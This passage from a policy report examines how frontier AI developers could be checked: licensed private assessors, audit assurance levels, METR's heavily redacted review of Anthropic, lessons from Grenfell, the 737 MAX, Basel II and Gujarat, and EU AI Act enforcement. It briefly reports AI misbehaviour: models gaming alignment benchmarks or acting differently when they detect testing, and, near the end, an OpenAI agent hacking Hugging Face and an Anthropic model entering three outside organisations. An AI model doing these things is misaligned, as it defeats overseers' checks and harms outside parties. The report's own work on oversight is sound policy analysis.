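The overlap with AISI could also grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to plan research with ARIA on how to verify claims about AI systems and trace what AI agents do. If ministers adopted this proposal while Clifford held both posts, an Anthropic employee would chair one of the two public bodies planning research on how to check companies like Anthropic.

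In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before it agreed that Clifford could keep the chair, and what stops commercially valuable information from passing, even by accident, from ARIA to his new employer. She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it, but the government does not appear to have answered publicly by early December.

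## Could private assessors do the checking under public supervision?

AISI does not have to do all the checking itself. Parliament could set the limit on risk, and the government could license private organisations to check that developers stay within it. The government could revoke these licences, and the developers would pay for the checks.

### How a regulatory market would work

The best-known version of this idea comes from Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the scheme would cover his own company. They start from two weaknesses in the usual approaches. Legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements at the speed AI needs. Industry bodies can write technical standards, but nobody elected them, and many of the choices involve values. Their remedy has five steps:

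1. Government sets the outcome. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's software approves fraudulent payments, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in driverless cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law obliges each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but the company chooses which.
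4. The private regulator checks the company. It might write rules and punish breaches, or build software that constantly samples a bank's transactions.
5. Government audits the private regulators and can take away the licence of one that fails.

Clark and Hadfield's original paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explained that the first step separates this from self-regulation. Under self-regulation, companies would choose the target as well as the method. According to Hadfield and Clark, even Eric Schmidt, who had wanted industry to go first, argued for a market in AI testing companies in January 2024.

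A Californian bill, SB 813, proposed a voluntary version of this approach. In the version State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. A developer that had its model certified could gain some protection if people harmed by the model sued. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar bargain.

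A voluntary scheme is easier to pass because developers who join get some protection from lawsuits. But that protection weakens another check on them. If a lenient assessor certifies a dangerous model, the certificate is worthless to the public, and victims also have a weaker case in court. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version doesn't have to offer this protection to get developers to take part, but it needs a legislature willing to impose it.

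### What an assessor needs to see

Most outside assessors today work from public information and publicly available products. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for audits, which they define as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to private information. The auditor would also judge the developer's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

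They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can judge | Who should use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly one system | Frontier developers generally; the best current practice is at this level |
| AAL-2 | More private information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well | The most advanced developers, in the near term |
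| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Very little on trust | The full range of systems, processes and risks; at AAL-4, whether the company is deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Nobody yet, because the methods do not exist |

Higher levels of audit require more access. This may include access to the inside of the model, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor with all this access could also examine models that the company uses internally and never releases.

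Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the conditions under which its findings hold, and to expire when those conditions change. For example, a developer that changed its safeguards the day before launch could no longer cite an audit from the previous month.

Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that might do these audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They have an interest in demand for audits, but they also know what assessors lack, and they admit that half of their own scale is out of reach.

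### The case for private assessors

Private assessors can pay staff more than AISI's ceiling of £145,000, and taxpayers do not have to fund them. METR, a non-profit funded by donations, reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In September Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Together that is about £1.5 billion, or three times the £480 million that the government has put into AISI. However, the companies have only said that they intend to invest this money, and "capacity" could include much besides checking Anthropic.

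Higher pay takes time to produce more experts. Private assessors recruit from the same small pool as AISI and the developers, so well-funded assessors could fill their posts partly by hiring staff away from AISI.

Specialisation is a stronger argument for private assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator alongside METR and Accenture. One assessor can concentrate on pathogens while another studies how models behave when they detect signs of testing, and neither has to wait for a civil service recruitment round to hire staff. Competition could reward assessors that develop cheaper or more reliable tests.

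Private assessors can also work across borders. Hadfield and Clark expect them to hold licences from several governments, which could agree to recognise each other's tests. This could avoid much duplicated work for Britain, where few frontier developers have their headquarters.

Private assessors can sometimes get access to a model when a foreign government cannot. AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, but METR did. METR had access to the model for ten working days and could see its written reasoning. It also received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff (METR, 2026). METR is American, so the case does not show that a British assessor would have fared any better than AISI.

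### Who picks the assessor, and who pays?

If developers choose and pay their assessors, assessors may compete by being lenient. A simple calculation shows when a licence would prevent this. Suppose an assessor has *k* clients, each worth the same, and a strict report always loses the client concerned. A lenient report keeps the client, but there is a probability *p* that government discovers the leniency and removes the licence, in which case the assessor loses all *k* clients. Measured in clients, strictness leaves it with *k* − 1 and leniency with (1 − *p*)*k* on average. Strictness pays at least as well when:

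*p* ≥ 1/*k*

The threat of losing its licence will keep an assessor with 20 clients strict if government catches leniency one time in 20. With two clients, government has to catch it one time in two, and with a single client, every time. The threat is therefore weaker in frontier AI, where there are only a handful of developers to assess. It works better on firms that also need the licence to assess banks and hospitals.

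Reformers have three main answers. A public body can pick the assessor, perhaps at random, so that the assessor no longer loses its client by writing a strict report. Developers can pay into a common pool that pays assessors at a fixed rate whatever they find. A second assessor, or AISI, can repeat a sample of the checks, which raises *p*. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat tested a similar combination, with encouraging results. Brundage and colleagues would add standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

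Anthropic accepts much of this. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company will pay Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic added in its October update that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but much of its business is helping companies and governments deploy AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

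Random selection also needs enough assessors to select from. If only three organisations can test for a particular danger, and one of them has recently worked for the developer, only two are left to choose from. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported a related point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face. She said of METR's new access to Anthropic that the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat also matter.

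### Could government tell a good assessor from a bad one?

Regulatory markets depend on government measuring the outcome. It can count cases of payment fraud, but the worst harms from frontier AI are rare, and government cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out which assessor was careless.

Suppose Parliament limits a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to 0.1% a year. A careful assessor enforces that limit, but a lenient one allows 1%. After ten years, the careful assessor has a 99% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance, so government could hardly tell them apart by results. It would have to judge their methods, which requires the kind of experts it had hoped not to need.

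Those methods are unsettled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because developers do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can debate it and standards can develop.

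This objection is serious for the largest risks, but it applies less to narrower claims. An assessor can establish whether a safeguard was switched on, whether the released model is the one that AISI tested, or whether a company followed its own safety framework. These checks do not require a mature science of how humans might lose control of AI, and nobody in Britain has a duty to carry them out.

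Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that would judge the assessors against government-approved standards and could withdraw their accreditation. It would need far fewer staff than a government that did every test itself, but they would have to be skilled enough to repeat an assessor's work and notice what the assessor had missed. AISI's staff are the obvious candidates in Britain. Private assessment would therefore mainly change the work of public experts, who would still be needed.

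### Britain's version

British ministers have so far supported the supply of assessors without requiring anyone to use them. In 2025 the government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, its term for checking and vouching for AI systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the roadmap aims to make the field more professional and innovative. It came with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, enough to pay one person AISI's top salary for about 76 years. Anthropic's share of the Accenture plan is nearly 70 times the size of the fund.

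The British AI assurance industry now adds a little over £1 billion a year to the economy and accounts for about 12,500 jobs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report the roadmap's forecast that it could grow to almost £20 billion a year by 2030 if government took the right steps. If the two sums measure the same thing, that implies roughly twentyfold growth within a few years. One projection puts the world market at $276 billion by 2030, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri give as the top of the range. All these figures cover AI assurance in general, including work such as checking recruitment software for bias, so they are little help in estimating how many British firms could examine a frontier model.

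To control quality, Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose that AISI help define what assessors of critical systems must be able to do, and that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) certify the firms that meet the requirements. UKAS, the national accreditation body, already checks the competence of laboratories and inspectors. A certificate would help a hospital or a power company choose an assessor. But UKAS needs an agreed standard to judge firms against, and frontier AI has hardly any. In an answer of 3 December, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister promised that AISI would publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami. Making AISI responsible for assessors as well would widen its remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would need a ministerial decision.

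Ministers have moved towards the idea this autumn. On 12 October they called AI verification an important part of reducing serious risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised details of support "in the coming months". On 30 November Burnham named independent verification as one of his four principles for AI. He wanted independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", to check whether developers manage risks effectively, according to the transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

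Britain has none of Hadfield and Clark's five steps in place for frontier AI. It has no required outcome, no licence and no obligation on developers to buy an assessment. The roadmap may still produce useful firms. American policy could give them customers sooner than British law will, because six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

### What Anthropic redacted

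In the same exchange with Burnham, Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had "redacted a lot of the evidence published by an evaluator" about using AI to keep AI safe. He was right about the redactions, but the report, by the evaluator METR, was about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had also removed the material before publication, so METR never published it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

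Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. A government could easily afford this work, which amounts to only about half a year for one person, so the hard part was getting permission to investigate.

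METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. That difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how urgently to act. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who want a narrower range must rely on METR's judgement.

METR reached its conclusions as an independent assessor should. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and expected the company to revise it.

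METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the public version of its risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. AISI could not have found this difference by testing a finished model.

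Anthropic's formal rights over METR's work varied during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication of the October review. By then it had agreed to newer terms for METR's embedded staff that give it no veto over their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

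| Published in 2026 | Subject of METR's work | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Could review and edit | METR approved the final wording |
| 20 October | Anthropic's own assessment of misalignment risk | Could veto or redact | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Could redact private information, but METR could disclose this | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

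The assessment with the deepest access also had the heaviest redactions. The October review used only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team saw data on training, staffing and use of AI that would be valuable to a rival. Deeper access gives assessors better evidence but limits how much of it they can publish.

METR takes no fees from the developers it assesses but depends on them for access, so pooled fees would not have solved this. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with several developers, companies could leave the process silently, and METR contested redactions only above a "relatively high bar". METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for disclosure. OpenAI has also made redactions, as Anthropic did. METR's Lucas Sato listed cuts to METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which he said had no effect on the conclusions.

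Byrne had asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. On 4 December White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply it or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The company's reason has some force, since helping rivals to speed up could make the danger worse, but it is only a reason against publication. Later that day Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, which would meet the concern if his committee can prevent leaks.

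Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a shortened report while giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A British licence could require this disclosure, with AISI receiving everything the assessor saw. Without that requirement, officials auditing an assessor would, like Byrne, be able to read the conclusion but not the evidence behind it.

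## What happened when other industries helped to check themselves?

Licensed AI assessors are still a proposal, but governments have let private organisations check other industries for decades. In building, aviation and banking, the people doing the checks often worked for the companies they checked or were too close to them. An experiment in India made pollution auditors much more honest.

### Building control in England

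The Building Act 1984 let English builders hire a private "approved inspector" instead of using the council's building control team. Ministers wanted more efficiency and choice, according to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up after the Grenfell Tower fire. The builder chose the inspector and paid the fee. The inspector could certify the finished work but could not make the builder correct it, because enforcement stayed with the council.

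An inspector who found a serious breach and could not persuade the builder to fix it had to hand the project back to the council. The panel heard that some inspectors may put this off to protect a commercial relationship. It also warned that competition can push fees below the cost of a proper inspection. Councils face the same pressure because they compete for the same customers. Their pay scales also make it hard to keep experienced inspectors, who can earn more at private firms.

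A fire in June 2017 killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a council-owned block of flats in west London. A council building control inspector had approved the refurbishment that added the tower's combustible cladding. Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell reviewing 130 projects at once* reported his evidence to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that his team had shrunk from 12 people to four or five and that he had about 130 projects open at once. Grenfell is therefore poor evidence that private inspectors are worse than public ones, because a public checker with legal powers also failed, while checking its own council's building.

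The Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed commercial interest for part of the wider problem. Private inspectors' interest in winning and keeping clients conflicted with their duty to the public, and competition created a similar conflict for councils. Many builders and architects had come to treat building control mainly as a source of advice. The Inquiry criticised the National House Building Council, the first approved inspector, for its reluctance to upset customers by revealing how widely they used combustible insulation on tall buildings.

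It also blamed central government. In a large test in 2001, one type of cladding burned violently, but officials neither published the result nor warned the industry. In 2013 a coroner who had investigated an earlier fatal fire asked for a review of the fire safety guidance, and the responsible department did not treat the request as urgent. By 2016 the department knew about the danger and still had not acted. Anyone who wants government to lead on AI safety has to account for this failure, because the state had both the evidence and the authority to act.

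The Building Safety Act 2022 stopped builders choosing their own inspector for higher-risk buildings, which a new national regulator now checks. In May 2026 the panel recommended ending that choice for other buildings too. Its chair, Dame Judith Hackitt, wrote that nobody starting from first principles would let the people carrying out building work "choose their own regulator". Under the panel's proposals, private firms would still do much of the inspection work, but public bodies would allocate it and issue the completion certificates. The UK government's initial response, *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), accepted the panel's diagnosis and promised to analyse the recommendations further.

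### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work because it could never hire enough engineers to check every component itself. Boeing selected and paid its own "authorised representatives", who were supposed to act for the FAA. The FAA kept the final decision on new designs, and in March 2017 it certified the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

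Both crashes involved MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' command. It acted on readings from a single sensor, and pilots were largely unaware that it existed. In September 2020 the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* described how warnings had failed to reach the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

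Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives suggests one reason for such silence. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Some of this conduct was within the rules. Boeing had no obligation to share the simulator result, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The FAA had the final say, but it based its decisions on information that Boeing's employees had filtered. More experts at the FAA might not have been enough. The House Transportation Committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists, who had judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe.

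Democratic staff wrote that account, and other inquiries were more favourable to delegation. A panel appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective. In October 2019, an international team of aviation regulators had judged that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved, but found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. The international team's explanation fits the evidence best, because manufacturers' employees had also helped to certify aircraft during the previous two decades, when flying became much safer.

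Congress let the FAA keep delegating safety checks to manufacturers, but a law of December 2020 gave the FAA the power to approve the individuals who do the work and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the certificate that confirms an individual 737 MAX is safe to operate, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022.

The FAA returned the job of issuing aircraft certificates to Boeing through a sensible trial. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA (2026) found comparable production quality whether it or Boeing did the checking, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for every 737 MAX and 787. The FAA had earlier said it was delegating again so that its inspectors could spend more time watching production.

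Such a trial works because Boeing builds many nearly identical aircraft. It would not have caught the MCAS fault, which was in the design, and every frontier model is in effect a new design.

### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, a loan to a very safe company needed as much capital as a loan to a risky one. Its successor, Basel II, let banks calculate the requirement from their own estimates of risk. Regulators had a good reason for this, since banks knew far more about their borrowers than officials did.

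The bank built and paid for the risk model. Its supervisor had to approve the model before the bank could use it, but no outside assessor checked it first. A lower estimate of risk reduced the capital the bank had to hold, so it could lend more.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, examined what German banks did with this freedom. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007 and let banks choose between their own models and a more traditional method. Banks that chose models moved their loans over in stages, so a single bank could have loans under both systems at once. The researchers used the German central bank's records of individual loans to compare loans under the two systems within the same bank, which removes many of the differences between cautious and reckless banks from the comparison.

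Banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more where they had more to gain. In a 2016 version of their paper, Behn and colleagues calculated that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates, or 50 to 100 more defaults per 10,000 loans than the models had predicted.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew about the extra risk when they set their prices and left it out of the figures they gave the supervisor. Without that evidence, an honest mistake could explain the gap, since the models were new and a financial crisis began soon after their introduction.

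Much as Stigler's theory of capture would predict, large banks also gained at the expense of smaller ones, most of which stayed with the traditional method.

Regulators later limited how much a bank could gain from a model that understated its risk. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed that models could not reduce a bank's total measured risk below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives £100 billion and the bank's models give £50 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion, even if the supervisor hasn't found the flaw in the models.

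Frontier AI has no standard method that could provide such a floor. The nearest equivalent would be a minimum set of safeguards for every frontier model, regardless of its developer's own assessment.

### The auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme began with a court order in 1996. It gave the regulator far more readings than its own inspectors could have taken. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The regulator kept the final decision and could close a plant that broke the limits.

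In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

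Under the old system, auditors' reports were often false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent engineers who took the same measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. They could measure accurately when they had an incentive to, so lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

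Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions follow a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to being cleaner than about 58% of plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, as one would expect if they feared the regulator might close them.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, their experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of the central pool or the repeat measurements. Copying only the central pool might bring a much smaller improvement. The regulator adopted random assignment more widely in 2015.

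### Skilled persons in British finance

British financial regulators often use private experts but make the decisions themselves. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person", usually from an accounting, consulting or law firm. The regulator therefore gets specialist help without having to keep every kind of specialist on its staff. The regulator sets the questions, the firm under review pays, and the regulator receives the report and decides what to do about it.

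The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used the power 31 times in the year to March 2026, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. Twelve of the reviews were about financial crime and only one was mainly about technology. The FCA completed 19 reviews that year, at a total cost of £47.6 million, or an average of £2.5 million each. That average would be a large bill for a small broker but trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic.

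The regulated firm appointed the skilled person in 26 of the 31 cases, and the FCA did so in the other five. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, leaves the appointment to firms even more often. It commissioned nine reviews in the three months to November 2025 and hired none of the reviewers itself (Bank of England, 2026). The Bank of England's *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27* lists four reviews for March to May 2026. The regulator hired the reviewer for one of them.

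So in most cases the firm both picks and pays its checker, as in Gujarat before the reform. But unlike in Gujarat, the regulator can reject the firm's candidate, and a reviewer that wants more of this work needs to keep the regulator's trust. These are plausible protections, though the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for Gujarat's reforms. The supply of reviewers is also small, even though the industry has had decades to train them. Eleven firms did all 31 of the FCA's reviews.

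Firms complain about the burden. Insurance Times quotes the view that the broader reviews "can feel like a fishing expedition" and need a lot of preparation. It also reports that, for brokers and insurers in one year, four reviews that the FCA contracted directly cost £1.9 million, while four by reviewers whom the firms chose cost £783,540. With so few cases, the difference may arise because the FCA directly contracted the hardest reviews.

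A review of Royal Bank of Scotland exposed a more serious weakness. The consultancy Promontory conducted it for the FCA and in 2016 reported widespread inappropriate treatment of struggling small businesses. The FCA published only a summary, so the Commons Treasury Committee published the full report in February 2018. That July the FCA said it could not discipline the bank's managers because its powers did not cover most of this lending.

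The dispute resembles Liam Byrne's request for METR's redacted evidence about Anthropic. But the FCA had the whole report and lacked the authority to punish the conduct the report described.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Why the state delegated | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Who had the final say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English building control | Efficiency and choice | The builder | The builder | Inspectors certified; councils enforced | Uneven inspection and rare enforcement, by public and private checkers alike |
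| Boeing 737 MAX | Too few FAA engineers | Boeing, from its own staff | Boeing | The FAA | The FAA missed vital facts, and 346 people died |
| German banks | Banks knew their borrowers best | Nobody: each bank used its own model | The bank | The supervisor | Banks under-reported risk |
| Gujarat, old system | Too few public inspectors | The plant | The plant | The pollution regulator | Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, when 59% were |
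| Gujarat, reformed system | Too few public inspectors | Random assignment | A central pool | The pollution regulator | 80% fewer false reports of compliance, and less pollution |
| Skilled persons | Occasional need for specialists | Usually the firm, with the regulator's approval | The firm | The regulator | Regular use, at high cost; little help where the regulator lacks powers |

A public body had the power to enforce in every case, including the worst ones, so that power alone was not enough to keep people safe. It did little good when companies controlled what the public body learned, as Boeing's employees and the German banks did. Gujarat's regulator had the same power to close plants before and after the reform, but could use it much better once the reports were true.

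Who pays the checker seems to matter less than who chooses them, sets their questions and rechecks a sample of their work. For example, firms pay skilled persons to answer the regulator's questions. However, only the evidence from Gujarat comes from an experiment. Grenfell and the 737 MAX are famous because they went wrong, and many buildings and aircraft that passed through the same systems have been safe.

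### Does the comparison hold for frontier AI?

Frontier AI has few settled standards. Gujarat's engineers could repeat an auditor's reading because everyone agreed on what to measure and what the limit was. A bank's estimate can be checked against the number of borrowers who eventually default. Two assessors who disagreed about the risk of losing control of an AI system would have no such test to show who was right.

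English building control is probably the closer comparison. Its rules mostly describe outcomes and leave inspectors to judge whether a design achieves them, so it is hard to prove that an inspector was too lenient.

For narrower questions, AI may be easier to check than a factory. A chimney's smoke changes from day to day, so an auditor whose reading is disputed can always say that the plant was cleaner last week. But a developer can give two assessors the same model, and each can run the same test thousands of times. Repeat checks by AISI could therefore be more conclusive than the engineers' checks in Gujarat, as long as the developer had not changed the model in between.

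The speed of AI progress is a bigger problem. The FAA watched Boeing's work for eight months before it trusted the company to certify individual aircraft again. At the pace AISI has measured, the cyber tasks that models can handle would become about three times as long in that time. An overseer could spend those months confirming that an assessor was good at testing one generation of models, then need to start again with the next. Rules about who picks the assessor and who sees the evidence would go out of date much more slowly.

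Where developers are based also matters. A council can stop work on a building in its area. British financial regulators can order a review of a foreign bank's British business because the bank needs their permission to operate in the UK. Aviation regulators have gone further. Britain banned the 737 MAX from its airspace a day before the US regulator, the FAA, grounded it, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

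A country that buys a product from abroad therefore does not have to rely only on the manufacturer's home regulator. But while banning the 737 MAX from British airspace meant the aircraft could no longer crash on a British town, making an AI model unavailable in Britain would not stop a criminal overseas from using it to attack a British hospital.

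## How do the United States and the European Union divide the work?

A British ban would not keep a dangerous model away from criminals abroad, so Britain's safety depends partly on how the United States and the European Union oversee the same developers. Like Britain, both let the company that made a frontier model decide whether to release it. However, EU officials can legally demand evidence and impose fines. The US federal government relies on voluntary promises and presidential pressure, while California and New York have passed their own laws.

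### What EU law asks of developers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates most AI according to how people use it, but it also has rules for general-purpose models themselves. Britain has no similar rules. The strictest EU rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

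Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year nobody could punish a breach. For models on the market before that date, developers generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The AI Omnibus, a recent package of amendments to the EU's AI Act, delays some of the Act's rules but not the enforcement date for frontier models. The main rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI inside certain regulated products.

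The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out steps for meeting the Act's broad duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it complies in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, each developer still writes its own safety framework, but the framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no threshold for manipulation, so the company has to deal with that risk separately to satisfy the Code. The developer must define levels of risk in measurable terms, say which it would accept, and go ahead only if the model stays within the accepted levels. It sends the framework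 and a report on each new model to the EU's AI Office, but doesn't need the Office to approve either one before release.

This comes close to the "enforced self-regulation" that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, except that no regulator approves the rules first. The developer still sets the actual limit on risk. Officials can challenge a weak limit, but they would have to argue that it breaches the Act's general duty to reduce systemic risk.

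The Code also calls for independent outside evaluation of these models, unless the developer shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exception should be hard to claim for a model much more capable than its predecessors. The second worries me more, because few organisations can do this work, and a shortage of evaluators could exempt the models that most need outside evaluation.

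### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and require a developer to reduce a risk. The Act lets the Commission seek access to a model through a programming interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. In serious cases the AI Office can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request can face a fine.

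The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of €4 billion that could save €40 million by skipping a safeguard would therefore face a fine of at most €120 million. Under the simple deterrence model used earlier, the AI Office would have to catch it at least one time in three.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official's figures of 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Even if all 72 people in those two teams worked on frontier models, they would be fewer than AISI's technical staff of about 100.

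McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote in July that the AI Office was adding 38 people. But according to Soares, the Commission had only proposed those posts, and they depend on the EU's budget for 2027.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The AI Office began more broadly, sending its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, about one for each member of the compliance team. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to 24 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September. The August date is more likely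 because Mätzler's firm represents companies that the Act covers.

### Does the Act reach inside the laboratory?

In October the AI Office took up two incidents from the summer: an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. AISI can only ask again if it finds a developer's answer insufficient.

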